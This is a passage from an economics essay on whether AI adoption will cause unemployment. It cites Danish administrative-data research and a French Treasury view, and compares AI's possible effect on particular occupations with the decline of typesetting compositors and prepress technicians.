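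They also cite Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who used administrative records to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or hours two years after adoption. DG Trésor is more cautious. It thinks too few firms use AI, and they have used it too briefly, for anyone to determine the total effect.

This is a good case against imminent mass unemployment, but it is much less reassuring for a particular occupation, because an economy can create more jobs than it loses while one trade shrinks by 5 per cent a year. New firms after 1978 hired few compositors, and many of those firms probably owned a Macintosh.

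The two sides disagree most about how long firms will take to reorganise. Esposito and Zhang's small dip depends on the gains spreading over at least several years. When they assume two years and existing businesses are slow to expand, paid hours across the economy fall by 1.1 to 1.9 per cent. If that loss fell entirely on a tenth of the workforce, that group would lose 11 to 19 per cent of its hours. Prepress technicians took two to four years to lose as much.
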